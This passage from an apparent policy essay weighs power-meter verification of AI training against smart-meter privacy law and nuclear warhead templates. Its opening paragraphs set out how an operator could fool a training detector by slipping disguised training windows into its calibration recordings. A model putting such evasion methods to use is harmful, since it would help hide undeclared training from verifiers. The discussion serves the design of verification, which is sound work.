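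A dishonest operator could get a similar result by training during the recording. In the second set, 18 windows of training were enough to hide the best-disguised run, because they made up 5.03% of the set and the threshold is the score that 5% of the set exceeds. Training in the first set instead leads the trees to treat it as normal. When it made up 7% of that set, the detector no longer flagged a run that retrained the whole model, though it still flagged a lighter method that trains only a small addition to the model.

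To check the detector, the verifier can have the chip run known training and see whether the alarm goes off. This exposes the mistake with the idle chip, since the faulty detector flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It doesn't expose the 18 added windows, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training with those in the set. The training used for the check therefore has to be as well disguised as the runs the verifier hopes to catch.

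### What the recording gives away

To be complete, the recordings must cover everything the operator does with its chips, which may include work for customers. They also contain about 200,000 readings a second from a probe next to the chip, where the signal is much more detailed than at a site meter.

The verifier doesn't need to keep every reading. A five-second window contains about a million readings, but the detector uses only 25 numbers calculated from them. The 680 windows used for the decision trees could therefore be reduced from about 680 million readings to 17,000 numbers. No published study appears to have tested what someone could learn about a model from those numbers, so it would be safer to keep them on a computer that both sides control.

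A zero-knowledge proof would be hard to use here. At the speeds Rial and Danezis measured, checking a single weighted sum of the readings from one probe would keep seven processor cores busy, and the detector needs many such sums for every chip. Proofs suit a slow meter at the site's input better, while an inspected computer is more practical for a fast probe.

### The warhead template

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. Yan and Glaser explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015) that treaties between the United States and Russia count warheads indirectly, through the missiles and aircraft that carry them. A treaty that limited the total number of warheads would require inspecting individual warheads, whose design is secret.

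One solution is to compare each warhead with a template, an object that both sides already accept as genuine. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that makes this comparison using only 16 numbers from an object's gamma radiation. An earlier version had been in use since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in sealed containers.

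Other designs are meant to keep even those few numbers from the inspectors. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that used neutrons to compare objects without acquiring data about them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an earlier system that placed a mask of unknown composition in front of the object. Inspectors could still compare a warhead with the template but couldn't work out its properties.

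Kimpson compares his recordings of declared work to a warhead template, because in both cases the hard part is showing that the reference is authentic. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) says that every measurement depends on the template's authenticity, but leaves open how to establish it because the answer would require classified knowledge of who has handled a country's warheads.

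One proposal is to take the template from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. A state needs its deployed weapons to work, so putting fakes among them would be a large risk. The closest equivalent at a data centre would be to record chips while they serve real customers, at times the inspectors choose at random. That would show that the recording contains the declared work, but it would not rule out other work, because a chip can serve customers and train a model at the same time.

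The verifier could avoid this problem by recording the declared work on its own chips, as Baker and colleagues propose. The signatures would then have to carry over to the operator's chips, but Kimpson's experiment used only one chip. Computing jobs also make less stable templates than warheads. A stored warhead stays nearly the same between inspections, whereas a few minutes of inference recorded on one day poorly matched the same work on another.

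## Which protections were adopted for household meters?

By the early 2010s, researchers had published designs for load-hiding batteries, masked sums, differentially private totals and private bills. Jawurek and colleagues surveyed the field at about that time and found that the only protections in use were rules, such as data-protection laws and voluntary codes. Since then, regulators have considered the technical methods and a few utilities have tried them, but no national programme appears to rely on any of them.

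The rules themselves differ a good deal from place to place.

| Place | Finest readings | Allowed without consent | Needs consent | How long the readings are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, law of 2011 | 15 minutes | yearly bill, house move, change of supplier, two-monthly summary, technical management | daily and 15-minute readings | in the meter, 10 days for 15-minute readings and 40 days for daily ones |
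| Naperville, Illinois, 2018 | 15 minutes | all collection by the city's utility | nothing, but police need a warrant or court order | up to three years |
| California, rules of 2011 | typically 15 minutes | billing, running the grid, regulated programmes | marketing and other secondary uses of identifiable data | no longer than the purpose requires |
| Britain, 2022 | 30 minutes | one reading a month | half-hourly readings (customers can also refuse daily ones) | no longer than the purpose requires |

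### The Dutch Senate and the compulsory meter

In 2008, the Dutch government proposed bills to put a smart meter in every home. The meter would send electricity readings for each 15-minute interval to the grid operator, which runs the local network. The supplier, which sells the electricity, would get daily readings. Anyone who refused a meter risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months' detention. In *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, Cuijpers and Koops (2012) describe the history of these bills, in which they played a part.

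The Dutch data-protection authority objected first. The minister then agreed that suppliers would need a customer's explicit consent for anything finer than daily readings. This satisfied the authority, and the lower house passed the bills. The Consumers' Association still wasn't satisfied and asked Cuijpers and Koops to test the plan against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life and the home. Article 8 allows a government to interfere with these only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a recognised aim, and is necessary in a democratic society.

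Cuijpers and Koops found that the plan failed on necessity because the government had not shown why detailed readings had to leave the house or why every home had to have the meter. If the aim was to help people save energy, a display in the home might work as well or better, without sending readings outside it.

Senators in the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, discussed these points on 7 April 2009, according to its record. One contrasted the grid operator's 35,000 readings a year with the customer's six reports. Another argued that a meter for a whole street or neighbourhood would give the grid operator all the data it needed. A supporter of the bills replied that the operator would see how much electricity a household used but not what it was for. This reply understated the privacy risk, since 15-minute readings can reveal long-running appliances.

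The Dutch Senate can't amend a bill, but it can threaten to reject one until the minister promises a second bill that changes it. The minister gave way during the debate and agreed to drop the penalties and make the meter voluntary. The Senate accepted the amended law in February 2011. It gave households four options:

- keep the old meter
- have a smart meter but tell the grid operator to stop reading it
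- accept the standard readings, about six a year
- consent to more detailed readings, with the right to withdraw that consent later

The law let people opt out of remote reading, but Jaap-Henk Hoepman, the computer scientist who later worked on masked sums, argued in Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!* that they should have to opt in instead. In 2017, only about 10% of consumers refused a smart meter and 2% had remote reading switched off, according to Van Aubel and Poll's *Smart metering in the Netherlands*. In more recent surveys about network charges that vary by time of day, CE Delft (2026) found that at most 15% of respondents were considering switching off their meter's data transmission.

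### What the Dutch built into the meter

The Dutch system also has some technical limits, though much simpler ones than researchers proposed. Van Aubel and Poll report that the detailed readings stay in the meter, which keeps 15-minute values for only ten days. The grid operators chose not to build a central database. When a supplier asks for readings with the customer's consent, the grid operator fetches them from the meter and passes them on without keeping a copy. A Dutch meter therefore holds 960 quarter-hourly readings at a time, while Naperville's utility could hold about 105,000 for each home.

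This means that if a meter breaks, its readings are lost, including the monthly ones used for bills. The limit also applies only to the grid operator, and suppliers and app companies usually store the readings they receive in their own databases.

The first meters had a switch for disconnecting a home remotely, which an attacker could have used to cut power to a hospital. New meters came without the switch, and grid operators disabled it in most older ones with a software update.

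Having a meter "administratively off" doesn't stop it from recording, and the grid operator can still communicate with it, for instance to install new software. After installing or updating a meter, the operator may read all its data for up to ten days to check that it works. The household's protection is the operator's legal duty not to read the meter at other times.

The rules tightened in one respect in January 2026, when a new Energy Act took effect. Meters must now separately measure the electricity a home takes from the grid and the electricity it sends back, according to the grid operators' association, Netbeheer Nederland (2025). Many old meters can't do this. Every small connection must have a smart or digital meter, and a state inspectorate supervises compliance, according to the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2025). So households have largely lost the first of the four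 options. They can still avoid remote reading, because another notice in the Staatscourant (2025) provides for meters that have no communication function or have it administratively switched off.

Grid operators also publish a list of what they may read and why. Netbeheer Nederland's *Goedgekeurde use cases* (2025), parts of which date from February 2026, sets a limit for each purpose. To investigate voltage problems, an operator may read ten-minute voltage averages for at most ten days. To find unregistered solar panels, it may read how much electricity a home sends to the grid for one week in each season. To correct its maps of which cable serves which house, it may read voltages once a year and must then delete the data.

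One entry on the list comes close to the aggregation that researchers proposed. To predict how much power a neighbourhood will need, an operator may use the sum of many homes' 15-minute readings but never an individual home's. If an area has too few homes to hide each one, the operator has to combine it with other areas. But the operator adds up individual readings that it already fetches for suppliers and app companies, so it can still look at a single home's readings, though a rule forbids it. Masking the readings would have made this impossible, and Defend and Kursawe's trial with a Dutch utility had already shown that masking was practical.

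### A search, but a reasonable one

*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) is a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, on a city-owned electricity utility that didn't let residents opt out of smart meters. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but it recorded the same data, which someone collected in person. A group of residents sued under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government.

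The court first asked whether taking the readings was a search. In 2001, the US Supreme Court had ruled that police searched a home when they pointed a thermal camera at it from outside, because the camera was not in general public use and revealed details they could otherwise have learned only by entering. The appeals court judged that 15-minute readings were at least as revealing. The city argued that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy its electricity, but the judges didn't accept that people meaningfully choose to be monitored by having electricity at home.

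The judges then weighed the intrusion against the benefits and found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the data, not police, and nobody entered the home. Under the city's rules, the utility would give customer data to the police only with a warrant or court order. The judges also noted that using too much electricity was not a crime in Naperville. As for the benefits, the meters helped restore power faster, let the utility charge less at off-peak times, and saved on visits to read meters.

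The ruling has limits. The case ended before a trial, so the court assumed that the residents' claims about what the data revealed were true. It warned that its conclusion could change if a city took readings at shorter intervals or made them easier for the police to get. The first half of the ruling may not last. Kerr (2018) points out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the readings count as a search only until smart meters come into general public use.

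### California and Britain: rules about purpose and consent

California mostly regulated what utilities do with meter data. A state law that took effect in January 2011 banned them from selling or disclosing customers' consumption data. That July, the state's utilities commission added detailed rules, which Jawurek and colleagues describe as the first comprehensive protection in the US and a template for other states.

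Westrich explains that the rules let utilities use the readings freely for primary purposes, such as billing and running the grid. For a secondary purpose, such as marketing, utilities need the customer's explicit consent, or data from which nobody could reasonably identify the customer. The commission based the rules on widely used privacy principles, including data minimisation, which means that a utility shouldn't collect or keep more data than its purpose requires.

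Removing names from a load curve often isn't enough to hide whose it is, so the exception for unidentifiable data gave utilities a reason to adopt stronger techniques. But in 2025 Westrich still presented those techniques as future steps. His plan starts with an inventory of the data, then adds differential privacy to published statistics, and ends with cryptographic calculations across several utilities.

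Britain made its meters voluntary, mainly because of privacy concerns and the resistance that compulsory meters had met in other countries, including the Netherlands. *Balancing Privacy and Access to Smart Meter Data* (Teng, Chhachhi and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules as of April 2022. Customers chose whether to share monthly, daily or half-hourly readings and could change their choice at any time. They decided separately whether the supplier could use the data for marketing or pass it on. Suppliers had to remind customers of these choices regularly and offer them a free display, so they could watch their own consumption closely without sharing the details. Under the rules that Jawurek and colleagues describe, a supplier could take readings without asking if it suspected a household of fraud.

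Britain also came closest to a formal decision on the technical methods. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, planned to use half-hourly readings to calculate how much each supplier owed for electricity, and its consultation on the data raised the possibility of using privacy-enhancing technologies. Teng and colleagues report that these weren't adopted because their costs and benefits were too poorly understood.

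### Why regulators preferred rules

Jawurek and colleagues give two other reasons for preferring rules. Politicians, companies and consumer groups can all understand and debate a rule, which is much harder with a cryptographic protocol. A rule is also cheap and easy to change, while a technical protection may be built into millions of meters. But rules are easy to break, and they work only if everyone who handles the data is honest.

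European data-protection law could have pushed utilities towards the technical methods, since data minimisation favours the least intrusive option when all else is equal. In practice, the options are rarely equal in other respects. Jawurek and colleagues note that a more private system may cost more simply because few people have built one. The higher cost discourages adoption, and without adoption the technology stays expensive.

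Masking and private billing went unused for these reasons, not because they failed, so the record on household meters is little evidence of whether they would work at a data centre. It does show that a technique can be well tested and need few resources to run, yet still go unused when a regulator has an easier option. Batteries are different because a household can buy one without anyone's permission, so a regulator doesn't need to adopt them. Their cost is probably enough to keep most families from using them for privacy.

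### Promises without a regulator

An AI agreement could copy the household rules almost word for word. It could allow the verifier to use power readings only to check for undeclared training, require it to delete them after a fixed time, and forbid it from passing them to companies. It would be harder to deal with a verifier that broke these rules.

Regulators and courts have power over a utility that misuses meter readings. European regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking data-protection law. Courts can stop a whole metering programme. That threat mattered in the Dutch debate, where one senator warned that the Consumers' Association would challenge the law under the human-rights convention if it passed.

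States that sign an AI agreement have no comparable authority above them. They could set up an inspectorate or a panel to settle disputes, but it couldn't make a major power pay a fine. A state whose data was misused could retaliate or leave the agreement, but the other side would still have the information. The injured state might also never discover the misuse. A regulator can demand a utility's records, but nobody can search an intelligence agency to see whether its analysts have looked at another country's load curves. A promise to use data only for an agreed purpose therefore protects states less than it protects a utility's customers, which makes it more important to limit what the verifier receives in the first place.

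The Naperville ruling would also be a poor model, because the court accepted the readings largely on the grounds that the city wasn't collecting them to catch anyone, whereas a treaty power meter is meant to catch violations. The judges were also wary of intervals shorter than 15 minutes, and the training detector needs at least two readings a second. Consent doesn't carry over well either, since an agreement that let any data centre refuse, as the Dutch and British rules let any household do, would verify very little.

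Operators can negotiate before the meter is installed, which few households could do. A family in Naperville had to take the meter the city had chosen, whereas a state can refuse to sign until its engineers have taken the proposed meter apart. It can also insist on a longer averaging window, sealed readings, or logs that never leave the building. The Dutch case suggests that negotiating first can make a large difference. Once the Senate had the power to reject the plan and an independent analysis of it, the compulsory meter became a voluntary one with far fewer routine readings in about two years.

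But governments hold that bargaining power, and some will have more than others. A company would depend on its own government to protect its secrets, and a small country that hosts foreign-owned data centres might have to accept a design that larger countries had agreed on.

Negotiating early is more important because the uses of a meter tend to grow. Cuijpers and Koops point out that the European rules behind the Dutch bills were meant to help people save energy, and that the government then added fraud detection and remote disconnection. If an AI agreement limited a meter's purpose only through a written rule, a verifier could widen that purpose without telling anyone. Building the limit into a meter that both sides had checked would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to introduce changes both sides wanted, such as a better test for hidden training, because they would have to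 agree on new software or a new meter and check it again.
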